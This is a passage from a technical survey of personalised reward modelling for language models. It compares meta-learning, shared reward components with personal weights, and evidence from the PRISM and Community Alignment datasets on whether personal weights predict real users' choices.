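Meta-learning for a chat assistant can treat each person as a separate learning problem. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (January 2026) describe Meta Reward Modeling, which scores a reply with a weighted sum of shared components. The model has two components, so it stores only two weights for each new person. The inner step adjusts these weights from a learned starting pair, while the outer step improves the starting pair and the components.

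The outer step also gives more influence to people whose choices the adapted model still predicts badly. It multiplies each person's loss by

influence = 1 / (1 + e^−((loss − threshold) / 0.5))

The threshold is set so that about half of the people in each round have losses above it. Someone whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets an influence of 0.73, and someone whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. Training was less stable when the formula switched sharply at the threshold instead of changing gradually.

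Cai and colleagues tested the method on 1,287 PRISM participants, who averaged six conversations each, and on 40 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the model on half of the people and held out the rest. For the Reddit data, they trained on 100 or 150 comparisons per person. The model then adapted to each held-out person using half of their PRISM conversations or 50 of their Reddit comparisons. The table shows how often it correctly predicted that person's remaining choices, averaged over 20 random splits.

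| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 per person | Reddit, 150 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Best earlier personalised method | 64.5% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older base model | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer base model | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

Most of the earlier methods used the older base model, so the third row gives the fairer comparison. There, the method beats the best earlier method by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points and a single model for everyone by 0.7 to 1.3 points. These gains are small for a method that has to learn about each person separately.

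The learned starting weights were still important. With so few choices per person, fitting each person's weights without them lowered accuracy on PRISM to 63.1%, below that of the single model for everyone. With meta-learning, accuracy was slightly higher than the single model's. Using more than two components didn't noticeably improve it. The researchers measured only predicted choices, so the study doesn't show whether people would like the replies of an assistant trained on these rewards.

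### Treating each language as a task

Developers have far more preference data in some languages than in others. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (July 2026) treat each language as one learning problem. They apply MAML either to a reward model or to the assistant, which then learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. After training on several languages, the model adapts to a new one with as few as 100 comparisons.

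The researchers used two language models, with 270 million and 7.1 billion parameters. The baselines either learned from the target language alone, trained on the other languages in the ordinary way first, or translated requests into a better-covered language and the replies back. With 100 comparisons, meta-learning raised win rates by up to 33.4% over the baselines. The advantage was clearest for the small model, while the large one sometimes only matched the best alternative.

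A reply counted as a win if a separately trained reward model scored it above the reply from the original, unadapted model. No speakers of the languages judged the replies, so the study shows that MAML can fit preference data in a new language quickly, but not that French or Romanian speakers would notice an improvement.

### Learning from invented people

Meta-learning needs several choices from each of many people, and such data are scarce. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) instead used language models to invent people, creating up to 1,500 personas for a task and more than a million preferences in total. In the inner step of their method, few-shot preference optimisation, the model receives a few of a person's choices in its prompt and then answers a new question, without any change to its weights. The outer step trains the model across many personas to use such choices well.

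Eight choices, each between two replies, can distinguish at most 2⁸ = 256 kinds of people. The model has to infer anything more about a person from what it has learned about the population. In one version, it first writes a description of the person and then a reply to suit that description.

The invented preferences had to be varied but consistent. A persona with no stated diet might favour vegan cakes in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. The researchers therefore had a language model add details to the persona until its description determined the choice. This reduced the uncertainty of the choices from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, where a coin toss has 0.69. They also regenerated data when personas disagreed too much, because meta-learning needs some overlap between people's preferences.

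On questions from held-out personas, an automatic judge preferred the personalised replies to the original model's 82.6% of the time, or 90.3% when the model wrote a description first. A model trained on preferences without any information about the individual user reached 72.4%, so much of the improvement did not require personalisation.

Singh and colleagues then tested the replies on 50 real people, using 11 questions. Participants preferred the personalised replies to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied replies 72% of the time. These results are encouraging for a method trained on invented people. However, participants didn't compare the personalised replies with those of the unpersonalised model that had scored 72.4%, so some of their preference may reflect replies that were better for everyone. The researchers also chose questions on topics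 such as travel recommendations and deliberately left out disagreements over values.

### When a new person is unlike the others

A learned starting point that saves Ana time can slow learning for Ben. Suppose everyone in the training population had Ana's weights, −2 for closeness and −1 for length. The starting point is then exactly right for Ana before she has answered anything. But Ben picks route A, which the model had given a 25% probability. One inner step with α = 1 raises this to 34%. Making the same choice again raises it to 43%, and a third time raises it above 50%. A program that started with both weights at zero would have reached 57% after his first choice, close to his true probability of 54%.

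Hejna and Sadigh expect learning from scratch to do better when a new task is very different from the earlier ones. They saw a milder version of this problem when a person taught a robot to close a door. The robot can do this by slamming its arm into the door, but their pretrained reward model gave higher rewards for grasping the handle first, probably because earlier tasks had required it. PEBBLE, which learns its reward model from scratch, didn't have this bias and made good progress.

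The tests on people provide little evidence about outliers, because the new users came from much the same population as the old ones. Cai and colleagues split each dataset at random and found almost equal accuracy for people inside and outside the training half. Singh and colleagues recruited participants evenly across genders and continents, two of the traits they had used to build the personas. A person whose tastes are unusual for their age, gender and continent could still differ greatly from everyone in the training data.

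Lin and colleagues did vary how far the training languages were from the test language. They trained on four Romance languages or on one of two groups of unrelated ones, such as Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi, and then adapted to French. The results were about equally good. The preferences may have been more alike than the languages, though, since the main dataset derives from a single collection of instructions, and Hindi and French speakers might well want the same instruction answered in the same way.

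Giving badly served people more influence during training helped only slightly. Among held-out PRISM users, average accuracy for the worst-served tenth was 37.9% with this adjustment and 37.2% without it. Both figures are worse than guessing, but they exaggerate the problem because, with only about three test conversations per person, some people will end up in the bottom tenth by bad luck. Concentrating training on the hardest tenth of users, instead of the hardest half, lowered overall accuracy and didn't help the worst-served.

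The inner step changes only the weights, so it also can't help someone like Dan if the shared components leave out his idea of "too close to the laptop".

### Ordinary pretraining as an alternative

MAML has to calculate how each inner step depends on the starting point, which makes training slower and more complicated. Ordinary pretraining trains one model on all the earlier tasks combined, then fine-tunes it on the new one. In the 2018 study by Xu and colleagues, this hurt more than it helped, but later comparisons are more favourable.

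*On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) covered three benchmarks and found that ordinary pretraining with fine-tuning did at least as well as meta-learning when the new tasks differed in kind from the training tasks. *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (2023) tested both methods on simulated walking, running and hopping robots, using 1 to 50 examples. It concluded that fine-tuning may be the more practical choice when more examples are available. Both studies trained behaviour directly, so they are only indirect evidence about learning rewards.

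The language experiments compare the two approaches on preferences. The table gives the larger model's win rates after it adapted to thousands of comparisons in the target language.

| Language | Comparisons | Target language only | Ordinary pretraining | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 8,000 | 64.9% | 56.9% | 65.2% |
| French | 40,000 | 67.4% | 73.7% | 71.4% |
| Catalan | 8,000 | 59.5% | 63.9% | 66.8% |
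| Catalan | 40,000 | 68.2% | 71.1% | 68.2% |
| Romanian | 8,000 | 59.1% | 63.0% | 64.5% |
| Romanian | 40,000 | 65.3% | 69.6% | 67.3% |

Meta-learning did better with 8,000 comparisons, and ordinary pretraining did better with 40,000. With the smaller model, however, meta-learning kept its lead at 40,000. The mathematical analysis by Lin and colleagues doesn't guarantee that meta-learning will do better than ordinary pretraining either. Whether it does depends on how the best solutions for the different languages are arranged around the one that ordinary pretraining finds.

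No single person will supply 8,000 comparisons, so the results with little data matter more for personalisation. In that setting, Cai and colleagues compared their method with a single reward model for everyone, but not with the simple alternative of fine-tuning that model on each new person's choices. On PRISM, the single model was within 0.7 points of their method when both used the older base model, so even a small benefit from fine-tuning could close the difference.

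In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (November 2026) show how much ordinary pretraining can achieve in robotics. They pretrained a reward model on 200 mostly short tasks, without an inner step. The model monitors a robot and estimates how much of a task is complete. Given a written list of steps, it identifies the step in progress and estimates how much of that step is done. If six of nine steps are complete and the seventh is half done, overall progress is 6.5/9. If the robot then drops a screw, progress falls back to 6/9.

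The researchers then adapted the model to two assembly tasks that take three to five minutes, building a model airplane and a model car. They used 15 or 100 labelled recordings for each. Pretraining reduced the error in all four cases, by 15.8% to 28.3%. With pretraining, 15 recordings gave a lower error than 100 without it, slightly lower for the airplane and clearly lower for the car.

Pretraining didn't help every model as reliably. The table shows how it changed the error of Grana and two earlier reward models, SARM and SARM2. Negative numbers mean improvement.

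| Model and what it reused | Airplane, 15 | Airplane, 100 | Car, 15 | Car, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grana, whole model | −19.4% | −15.8% | −21.5% | −28.3% |
| SARM2, whole model with steps matched by hand | −9.7% | +4.4% | −18.2% | +2.2% |
| SARM2, part of the model | −2.9% | +22.2% | −9.1% | +15.6% |
| SARM, part of the model | +24.4% | −28.7% | −10.0% | −1.8% |

SARM has a component that recognises a fixed set of steps, and a new task requires a new component. SARM2 has a fixed vocabulary of actions, so someone has to match a new task's steps to it by hand. Grana takes any description in words, which lets it keep the whole pretrained model. That probably explains part of its advantage, although the models differ in other ways. Cao and colleagues did not test a meta-learned version of Grana, which might have adapted even better.

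Task progress is also easier to share across users than a preference. Ana and Ben would agree on whether the airplane's wing is attached, so a model can learn this from anyone's recordings. It still has to learn from each of them how close a mug may come to the laptop.

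## Shared reward components with personal weights

A model can learn from Ana and many other users which properties of a route people care about, but not how close Ben will let a mug come to his laptop. If Ben cares about the same properties, the model only needs to learn how much weight he gives each one. Several methods published between 2024 and 2026 build reward models on this idea.

### The reward-feature model

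Barreto and colleagues also model a person's reward as a weighted sum, but of shared components instead of taught concepts. One language model computes all the components, and its final layer outputs one score for each. In the main comparisons, the language model had two billion parameters and each person had 32 weights.

Training the model requires knowing which choices came from the same rater, but an arbitrary ID number for each rater is enough. The program starts without useful components or weights, and adjusts both to raise the probability the model assigns to the raters' choices. Because all raters share the same components, a component reduces the total loss most when it helps explain many people's choices.

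A model with too few components can't represent how the raters differ. If it has too many, each rater could end up with private components. This would amount to a separate reward model for every rater, with little to reuse for anyone else.

After training, the program freezes the components. Fitting a new person's weights is then a logistic regression, as it is with taught concepts. The loss is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. Unlike Meta Reward Modeling, the method doesn't train a starting point for the weights. Neither method can help a person whose preferences depend on something the components leave out.

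### Why extra raters help more than extra answers

Components learned from 20 people may suit those 20 and nobody else. Barreto and colleagues derived an upper limit on this risk. Suppose m raters, drawn at random from the population, each judge n pairs. For any one model, the gap between its average loss on their choices and its average loss across the population satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

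gap ≤ (1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18 × g × m × (V_within / n + V_between))]

Here g is ln(2/δ), and the loss is capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. V_within measures how much the loss varies across the same person's comparisons, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies from person to person.

More answers per rater shrink only V_within / n. As n grows without limit, that term vanishes and the bound settles at a floor:

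(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18 × g × m × V_between)]

With enough answers, a developer knows exactly how well the model predicts each of the 20 raters, but still has only 20 people to use in estimating how well it will predict a new rater. Adding raters shrinks the whole bound at a rate of roughly 1/√m, where m is the number of raters.

The same formula shows how to spend a fixed budget of answers. The largest part of the bound is usually

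√(2 × g × (V_within / (n × m) + V_between / m))

The budget fixes n × m, so the first fraction stays the same however the developer divides the answers. The second fraction shrinks as m grows. The table gives the full bound for the invented values δ = 0.05, V_within = 0.04 and V_between = 0.01.

| Raters | Answers from each | Total answers | Upper limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.149 |
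| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.148 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.030 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.014 |

The bound is lowest when every answer comes from a different rater. This doesn't suit the reward-feature model, because one answer gives very little information about a rater's 32 weights. To apply the theory to new people, Barreto and colleagues treat fitting the weights as part of the model, which requires extra answers from each person. A sensible compromise is to collect enough answers from each rater to fit their weights, then use the rest of the budget for new raters.

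A second version of the bound covers the model that best fits the training data, and it grows with the logarithm of the size of the model family the program chooses from. Personal weights enlarge that family, so they may increase the amount of data needed. The extra data may be worth collecting if people disagree, because personal weights can then lower the best achievable loss, but the weights bring no benefit if everyone has the same preferences.

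### Tests with simulated raters

All the raters in the experiments by Barreto and colleagues were simulated. For the main tests, the researchers wrote formulas for 13 properties of a reply, such as its length, its share of adverbs, how often neighbouring words alliterate, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the request. Each rater liked or disliked each property, which allows for 8,192 possible raters, and always chose the reply with the higher total score. The program never saw the formulas and had to learn reward components from the raters' choices.

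In the standard setting, 60 simulated raters supplied the training choices, and each had a 70% chance of liking any given property. The researchers then adapted the model to 500 held-out users. The table shows how often the model predicted their choices on new pairs.

| Examples from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

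A single reward model for everyone reached 62.6%. Ten examples were enough to beat it, but five were not. Most of the improvement came within the first 30 examples, though the accuracy at 30 is uncertain by about eight percentage points. Accuracy also improved as the number of training raters rose from 20 to 100, as the bound predicts.

The researchers also tried a simpler approach, freezing all but the last layer of the single reward model and refitting that layer to ten choices from each held-out user. Accuracy was 62.9%, practically the same as without adaptation. The model had been trained on everyone's pooled choices and had evidently not learned the properties on which people differed, so refitting its last layer could not add them. This counts against the simplest way to personalise an existing reward model, at least when people differ over such unusual properties.

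Two language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the ten choices in their prompt. Newer models might do better. The task was also unusual, because alliteration and vowel counts have little to do with what usually makes a reply good.

In another test, the adapted model and the single model each picked the best of up to 40 replies to each request. The simulated users preferred the adapted model's pick more often than the single model's, and its lead grew with the number of replies.

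These tests favor the method because the simulated users did add up weighted properties and never made mistakes. In a less favorable test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models in place of people, eight on one dataset and ten on another. In each round, they trained on the choices of all but one reward model and adapted to the remaining one with 50 examples. They kept only pairs on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority. The reward-feature model matched or clearly beat both the single model and the refitted last layer in most cases.

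The stand-ins for users were reward models that developers had trained on human preferences, so nobody designed the preferences they encode to fit the method. Each model reflects an average over many people, and the researchers expect a larger advantage with real individuals, whose preferences vary more. But individuals also contradict themselves, unlike reward models, and this inconsistency could reduce the advantage.

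### LoRe and PReF

Two other groups proposed nearly the same model in 2025. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts an idea from recommender systems, where people's scores for items can be arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. If people's tastes have a few patterns in common, every row is a mixture of a few basic rows, so a program can fill in the whole table from a small number of known entries. Mathematicians call such a table low-rank, which gives the method its name.

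A table can't have a column for every possible reply, so LoRe replaces the basic rows with functions. In the experiments, an existing reward model turned each reply into 4,096 numbers, and LoRe learned a matrix that converts these into a few component scores. The rest of the reward model stayed frozen.

LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so they can be read as shares, such as 70% of one component and 30% of another. Because everyone has the same total weight, LoRe cannot represent the difference between Ana and Ben if they have the same priorities but Ana chooses more consistently. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports that a bug in the data preparation affected LoRe's original accuracy figures, so later comparisons are a better guide.

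*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called PReF, which allows weights of any size and sign. The paper focuses on two practical problems. The first is that training multiplies unknown weights by unknown components, so the loss has many local minima and the result depends on the random starting values. To get better starting values, PReF uses a table of choices with a row for each person, a column for each pair of replies, and a 1 wherever the person preferred the first reply. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds the few patterns that best reproduce the table. PReF then refines these patterns by minimising the usual −log P plus a penalty on the squared weights. Without the starting patterns or the penalty, results varied more from one run to the next.

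The table is useful only if many people have judged the same pairs. PRISM participants each had their own conversations, so the researchers had language models simulate extra judgements, giving 50 for each prompt.

PReF's second problem is which questions to ask a new person. For each possible question, let Δ be the list of differences between the two replies' component scores. The program sums up what it has learned so far in a matrix

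H = sum over past questions of P × (1 − P) × ΔΔᵀ + β × I

where I is the identity matrix and β the strength of the penalty. A question adds most to H when the model had considered both answers equally likely. The program then looks for a new question with a large value of

Δᵀ H⁻¹ Δ

This value is high when Δ points in a direction that earlier questions barely covered. If Ben has compared many short replies with long ones, but never a formal reply with a casual one, the replies in the next question will probably differ in formality. Fifteen answers to questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 answers to random questions.

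Most of PReF's tests used people simulated by language models, but one small study used 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 choices, from which the program inferred their weights, and then 15 more between a standard GPT-4o reply and a personalised version of it. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging because the components came entirely from simulated people. However, nobody saw replies personalised for a different volunteer, so some of the advantage may come from changes that most people would have liked.

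### Ideal points and encoded users

In a weighted sum, if more of a component is good, even more is better. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from an assumption introduced by the psychologist Clyde Coombs in 1950, that everyone has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. If Ana's ideal reply has 150 words, she prefers 140 words to both 50 and 300. A weighted sum with length as its only component can only favour the longest or the shortest reply.

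The two assumptions are closer than they look. If f is a reply's length and a is Ana's ideal, then

−(f − a)² = −f² + 2 × a × f − a²

The last term is the same for both replies in a comparison, so it cancels. This leaves a weighted sum of two components, f² and f. The weight on f² is −1 for everyone, and only the weight on f is personal. The same algebra works when f is a list of numbers. A reward-feature model could therefore represent ideal points if it also learned the squared component. PAL builds that component in and gives it the same weight for everyone.

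PAL learns a few shared prototypes and represents each person's ideal point as a weighted average of them, instead of learning a separate ideal point for each person. The weights are again non-negative and sum to one. If the prototypes are at 100 and 200 words, Ana's ideal point is halfway between them, but no weights can produce an ideal point of 300 words. In a second version of PAL, the ideal point changes with the request. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula.

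*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) represents each person with a short code instead of weighted components. One network, the encoder, summarises a few of the person's comparisons in this code, and a second network computes the reward from the code and a reply. The encoder outputs a bell curve over possible codes instead of a single one, so the width of the curve can express uncertainty. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises curves that stray far from a standard one.

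The code can change the reward in any way the second network has learned, so this method could in principle handle Cara, who cares about closeness only when the mug is full, even if no single component combined closeness and fullness. However, the encoder must already have learned to recognise people like the new user. In a comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues with simulated users, replies based on variational preference learning beat unpersonalised ones 78% of the time after five answers, and 80% after both 10 and 20. PReF started at 77% but improved to 83% after 10 answers and 85% after 20. PAL reached only 61% after 20 answers.

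Poddar and colleagues also tested their method on four simulated users, who judged replies by helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or how well they followed instructions. Accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 53.5% for a single reward model. All four users had also supplied training data, so the test did not measure reuse for new people. The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues reached 61.6% in a similar test, so Poddar and colleagues' more flexible method showed no clear advantage.

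### Variational reward factorization

An estimate of Ben's weights based on three of his choices is less certain than one based on 30, but a fitted list of weights doesn't show this difference. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (April 2026) combine shared components with an encoder that tracks this uncertainty.

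The encoder turns each of Ben's comparisons into a bell curve over his possible positions in a space of preferences. The program then combines the curves, giving narrower ones more weight. If one curve is centered at 1 with a variance of 1, and another at 4 with a variance of 0.5, the second counts twice as much, and the combined curve is centered at 3 with a variance of 1/3. The combined variance shrinks with every added comparison, even when the comparisons contradict each other, so it can reflect a person's inconsistency only through the variances that the encoder gives to single comparisons.

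Each shared component has a bell curve in the same space. The program measures the distance between Ben's curve and each component's curve, counting differences in position and width, and gives closer components more weight. As in LoRe, the weights are non-negative and sum to one.

The method also makes predictions more cautious when the components disagree. Suppose Ben's weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The first component favours reply A by 2 points, and the second favours reply B by 1 point. The weighted lead of reply A is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, which normally means a 69% chance that he prefers it. Variational reward factorization also computes the weighted variance of the two leads, here 2.16, and uses

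adjusted lead = lead / √(1 + π × variance / 8)

The adjusted lead is 0.59, and the chance falls to 64%. This is reasonable if the mixed weights reflect uncertainty about which component Ben cares about. But if he is known to care about both, the formula wrongly treats his mixed taste as uncertainty.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets. PersonalLLM contains replies scored by ten reward models, and each of its simulated users follows a mixture of those scores. The Reddit summaries and PRISM contain choices by real people. The table gives accuracy for held-out users. The Reddit results use 150 comparisons per training user. The PersonalLLM column covers the most varied group of simulated users, in which nearly every user follows just one of the ten reward models.

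| Method | PersonalLLM (simulated) | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| Variational reward factorization | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

The new method did best throughout, but it beat the single model by only 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points for real people, compared with 4.6 for simulated users. None of the three older methods in the table beat the single model by more than 0.6 points on any dataset. For PersonalLLM users in its training data, PReF was 94.4% accurate, almost as good as the new method, but its accuracy fell to 81.1% for held-out users.

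The results also depended heavily on the extra terms in the training objective. Removing either the cautious predictions or the penalty that keeps the components distinct lowered accuracy for held-out PRISM users to about 58%, below that of the single model. The full method's predicted probabilities were more accurate than the single model's on PRISM, with an average error of 2.7 percentage points instead of 8.4, but slightly less accurate on the larger Reddit training set. Fitting a new person's weights takes 0.6 milliseconds, because the encoder needs only one pass, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for LoRe, PAL and PReF. This difference adds up for a service with millions of users.

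The methods differ mainly in what they assume about people:

| Method | What describes a person | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model, PReF | Weights of either sign | Everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same components |
| LoRe | Non-negative weights that sum to one | As above, and nobody needs a negative weight |
| PAL | Non-negative weights on prototypes | Everyone's ideal lies between the prototypes |
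| Variational preference learning | A short code with a range of uncertainty | The encoder can recognise new people from a few choices |
| Variational reward factorization | Non-negative weights from an uncertain position | As for LoRe, and the encoder can place new people among the components |

### Opposite tastes and non-negative weights

Suppose Ana wants brief replies, Ben wants long ones, and the model has a single component b that measures brevity. When reply A is briefer than reply B, A's lead is

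w × (b(A) − b(B))

for each of them, with their own weight w. The bracket is positive. If weights can't be negative, the lead can't be either, so the model can never predict that Ben prefers the longer reply. If the weights must also sum to one, a single weight is always 1, and Ana and Ben get exactly the same reward. A negative weight for Ben solves the problem at once.

LoRe can avoid this problem by adding a second component equal to −b. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give Ana a reward of 0.8 × b, and swapping the weights gives Ben −0.8 × b. Eldagla and colleagues confirmed this with 60 simulated people who often wanted opposite things. With one component, LoRe was right 50.9% of the time, which is about chance, while a model with signed weights reached 89.0%. With two components, LoRe reached 88.8%.

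The restriction costs less when there are more properties. To represent every combination of likes and dislikes for d properties, non-negative weights need only d + 1 components. For brevity b and formality f, three are enough: b, f and −b − f. Ben, who wants long replies and doesn't care about formality, gets weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, since

0.5 × f + 0.5 × (−b − f) = −0.5 × b

The prediction is right, but anyone reading the weights would conclude that half of what Ben wants is formality.

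### Why a component need not have a name

Signed weights don't make the components any easier to read. As the earlier example of "closeness plus length" showed, different sets of components can give exactly the same rewards. Mixing them can even reverse the sign of a weight. Suppose Ana's weights are 2 for brevity and 1 for formality, and Ben's are −1 and 1. Now replace the brevity component with "brevity plus formality" and leave the formality component alone. To get the same rewards as before, Ana's weights must become 2 and −1, and Ben's −1 and 2:

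Ana: 2 × (b + f) − 1 × f = 2 × b + f

Ben: −1 × (b + f) + 2 × f = −b + f

Ana still likes formal replies as much as before, but her weight on formality is now negative.

The same trick works for any number of components. Let w be a person's list of weights and φ the list of a reply's component scores. If M is an invertible matrix, meaning that its effect can be undone, then

w · φ = ((M⁻¹)ᵀ w) · (M φ)

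where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The program can mix the components with M and undo the mixing in everyone's weights, as both Shenfeld and colleagues and Eldagla and colleagues point out. No prediction changes, even for people who join later, so more comparisons can't reveal which set of components is the right one.

This is harmless if the model only predicts choices, but it matters when someone edits a weight. If Ana no longer wants formality to count and sets its weight to zero, her reward in the original model becomes 2 × b, as she intended. In the mixed model it becomes 2 × b + 2 × f, so formality counts twice as much as before.

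The constraints in these methods remove only part of the freedom in choosing components and weights. PReF's penalty on squared weights doesn't change when the program rotates the components and the weights together. Requiring non-negative weights that sum to one rules out many mixtures of components, but not all. Suppose Ana cares only about component c₁ and Ben only about c₂. The program could instead use 1.5 × c₁ − 0.5 × c₂ and 1.5 × c₂ − 0.5 × c₁ as its components. Ana's weights would then be 0.75 and 0.25, which meet the constraint, and she would appear to have mixed tastes even though her reward would still be exactly c₁.

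A developer can choose which directions to use by convention. Shenfeld and colleagues ranked the directions in their simulated data by how much of the variation each one explained. They then showed GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring replies for each direction and asked for a label. Some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched traits that the researchers had given the simulated users. But this convention selects the directions along which this particular population varies most. A different population or convention could produce different directions and labels from equally accurate models.

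Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made components for agreed qualities such as factuality. A concept that Ana has taught could be added in the same way, and it would offer a firmer starting point because its scores would stay fixed whatever the program did with the other components. Its weight could still be misleading, though. In the example above, the formality component never changed, yet Ana's weight on it went from 1 to −1 because the other component had come to include some formality. A developer could prevent this by requiring the learned components to be uncorrelated with the taught one across a fixed set of replies.

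## Do personal weights predict real people's choices better?

Personal weights work well for simulated users, whom researchers design to differ in ways that weights can express. Real people may not differ in these ways. When predicting real people's choices, methods that combine shared components with personal weights have usually beaten a single reward model by at most two percentage points. In tests by Eldagla and colleagues, the personal weights did not improve predictions.

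### PRISM and Community Alignment

Most of these tests use PRISM, a dataset from late 2023. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, each hold about six conversations with language models. Two conversations were about anything the participant liked, two about the participant's values, and two about something controversial. Participants wrote their own opening messages, read up to four replies from different models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which wrote two replies at every later turn. Researchers turn the ratings into preference comparisons by treating the higher-rated reply as the chosen one.

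PRISM makes it hard to separate people's tastes from the subjects they discussed. Participants picked their own subjects, so almost no two people judged the same replies. If Ana prefers a cautious reply about abortion and Ben a blunt one about job interviews, the difference may come from their tastes or from the subjects. From the second turn on, both replies came from the same model and were more alike than those in the first turn. The models were also told to stay within 50 words, so the data can show little about who prefers long explanations.

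People can reveal a preference only if the replies on offer differ in the relevant way. Someone who is grieving may want a reply that draws on their faith, but if every reply is secular, their choice won't show it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often such gaps occur. They sorted replies from 21 models along two scales from international research on values, one of which runs from traditional to secular. When a model wrote four replies to an everyday message in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a reply that expressed traditional values. When the researchers asked for four replies "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

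Varied replies also made values easier to learn. The researchers had an AI judge choose between replies to PRISM's messages according to a single value, such as tradition, and fine-tuned models on its choices. With PRISM's original replies, the fine-tuned models expressed the value better than the original model about half the time, no better than chance. With varied replies, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time.

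Zhang and colleagues then used varied replies to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median participant made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. For 2,582 messages, at least ten people judged the same set of replies. The 15,000 participants that Eldagla and colleagues cite were in a separate survey by Zhang's team. Community Alignment should therefore be better than PRISM for detecting personal preferences.

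### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla and colleagues tested personal weights on both datasets with a method they call Reward Basis Decomposition. It treats each person's weights as a sum:

personal weights = population weights + personal deviation

If the population weights are 1 for brevity and 1 for formality, and Ben's deviations from them are −1.5 and 0, his own weights are −0.5 and 1. The population weights and the shared components together give the *population direction*, the part of the reward that is the same for everyone. The program learns the components, the population weights and the deviations at the same time, and it penalizes the size of the population part and the size of the personal part separately.

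After training, the researchers set every deviation to zero and measure the accuracy again. Any drop shows how much the personal deviations contributed. Most other studies compare a personalised model with a separately trained single model, and the two may differ in other ways, such as how easily they memorise their training data.

For Community Alignment, the researchers used 200 people who had each supplied at least 50 English-language pairs (median 225). An existing reward model, without further training, predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. Reward Basis Decomposition did three percentage points better, and all of the gain came from the population direction. The personal part changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. LoRe did 3.2 points worse than the existing reward model. It had memorised its training data, predicting 99.5% of the choices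 it had seen but only 61% of new ones.

Weakening or removing the penalty on the deviations made no difference, so the penalty probably wasn't holding them too close to zero to be useful. The personal part didn't help the 37 people with at least 250 pairs either.

Personal weights also didn't help predict new people's choices. The researchers trained the model on 140 people, froze everything except the deviations, and fitted a deviation for each of 60 held-out people. The table shows accuracy on their remaining choices, averaged over three runs.

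| Pairs from the new user | Population direction only | With a personal deviation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

With five pairs, adapting to the person lowered the score by 1.2 points on average. That drop is no larger than the variation between runs, so it's uncertain whether adapting does harm, but it showed no sign of helping at any number of pairs.

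The population direction, by contrast, carried over well to new people, predicting held-out users' choices 2.9 points better than the existing reward model did. When the researchers split 941 participants into two halves, the direction learned from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own direction (67.0% against 67.2%). A preference for long replies doesn't explain this accuracy, since always picking the reply with more words would have been right only 50.8% of the time.

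On PRISM, the population direction raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%, but a direction fitted to one participant predicted that participant's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else. The population direction learned from PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, below the existing reward model's 63.6%. The datasets differ in their questions, replies and participants, and any of these differences could explain this result.

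### Planted preferences

A method may find no personal preferences because it cannot detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues tested the method on data they knew contained such preferences.

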